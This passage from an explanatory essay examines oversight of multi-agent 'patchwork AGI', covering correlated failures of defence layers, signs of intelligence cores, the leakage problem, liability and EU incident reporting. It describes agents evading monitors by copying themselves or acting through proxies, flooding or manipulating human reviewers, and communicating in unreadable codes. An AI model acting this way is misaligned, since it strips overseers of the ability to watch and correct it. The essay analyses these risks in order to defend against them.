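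Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers provide a robust defence only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous episodes, independently of the others, only one episode in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose every layer except the agents' own safeguards relies on the same activity log, and 2% of the episodes never appear in it. The agents' safeguards miss a tenth of those, so about one episode in 500 gets through, roughly 20 times as many as when the layers fail independently. Overseers that run on the same model as the agents they watch could also share those agents' mistakes.

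### Signs of a patchwork AGI

A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a network that gradually became generally intelligent might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for three signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.
- New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents form stable, closely connected sub-networks, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

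The first sign applies the union baseline to a live market, and checking it would take a lot of work. A market's records show only what the group did, so for a group of 50 agents, an evaluator would have to give the same task to each agent alone, with enough time and computation for a fair attempt. Evaluators could test only a sample of tasks, but they would still have to decide whether an agent working alone gets the tools that the others brought.

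Tracking a network's new abilities requires a list of its known ones, but a network may show an ability only when someone asks for it. If a customer requests a new kind of report and the agents deliver it, they may have been able to do so for months. How often new abilities seem to appear would then depend partly on what customers request.

Close connections are easier to observe, since the operator can record who contacts whom. In the Hugging Face incident, such a record would have exposed the coordinating agent. But frequent contact is weak evidence of ability, as the bureaucratic Minecraft colony suggests. Ordinary supply chains also have stable partners. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 closely connected groups, one of which is a real intelligence core, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms for one real case. Agents can also hide a stable group by deleting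 and copying themselves or by acting through proxies, and Tomašev and colleagues say monitoring must account for this.

The signs are more useful together. A group that becomes more closely connected, gathers computing power and suddenly solves harder tasks deserves investigation even if nobody can prove that it has passed a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend following trends as well as fixed thresholds.

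### Can the market stay closed?

Agents are valuable because they can do things outside the market, such as placing orders or changing software. Each of these actions could also let a dangerous ability escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and don't claim to have solved it. They propose a partly open market in which people approve important actions. They want to start with narrow uses to learn which designs work.

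Human approval has limits. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged about 30,700 messages an hour. If checking each message took a minute, keeping up would have required more than 500 people reading at all times. Checking only actions that affect the outside world would take far fewer people, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable network might flood its reviewers with requests or manipulate them. Nugteren adds that agents may learn to communicate in codes that people can't read.

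The July incident also shows that isolation can fail, because OpenAI didn't keep the agents apart even though it controlled the computers. An operator of a commercial market would have a harder task, because it would have to let agents communicate while stopping the harmful exchanges.

The harder objection is that nobody has to join. Two companies can connect their agents over the open internet, where no operator can check certificates or stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents and insurers will demand certificates. These incentives could attract businesses that need customers' trust, but criminals and companies that save money by skipping the safety checks would have much less reason to join.

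Governments could make membership compulsory, but that would make the operator very powerful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement. They also accept that a company, a government or a patchwork AGI that captured the enforcement system could turn off the safeguards or use them as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the overseers accountable but don't have a finished design.

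### Who answers for the harm?

When many agents contribute to a harmful result, it may be impossible to say which one caused it. Tomašev and colleagues draw a comparison with company law, under which a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee was at fault. But a firm has a registered name, property and a list of employees. A temporary network has none of these unless someone creates them, so the comparison works best inside the proposed market.

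Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to identify the cause. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which advanced AI named the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the step that went wrong 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Newer models may do better, but investigators of a real incident would often have fewer records, because each company has only its own logs.

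In an earlier experiment that Nugteren cites, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when each worked alone. Neither model broke its own safety rules, so neither developer would have had an obvious violation to report. Nugteren says the failure came solely from the interaction, but the original paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, is about people who deliberately combine models, who are sometimes easier to hold responsible than a network.

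### Identifiers and incident reports

Some measures don't require a closed market. Nugteren recommends that agents carry identifiers that other systems can verify, along with certified information about their tools, autonomy and data handling. Companies would keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an exchange, with more detail where the risks are greater. An investigator could then ask each company for the relevant logs. The technology is at an early stage, and Nugteren wants trials before it becomes a legal standard.

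An identifier shows whose agent took part, but not whether the result was harmful. Identifiers also depend on cooperation, since someone who builds an agent for crime would not give it a truthful one. Banks, software repositories and other services could refuse unidentified agents, which would protect important targets without requiring a single operator to run the whole network. The agents in the July incident ran on one company's computers, so identifiers would have helped more with tracing which agents took part than with finding their owner.

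Knowledge of incidents is similarly divided. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If an incident involves both kinds of provider, each authority may receive only part of the account. Nugteren proposes joint investigations across companies and a way for researchers and users to report suspected incidents. Outsiders may notice a pattern that no single company could see in its own logs. California's law already provides for reports from the public as well as from developers.

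According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for those providers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several organisations and researchers object that the strictest duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves, and say they want the EU to be able to verify it. The Commission knew which companies to ask in these cases, but after an incident among many companies' agents, it would first have to find out whose agents were involved.
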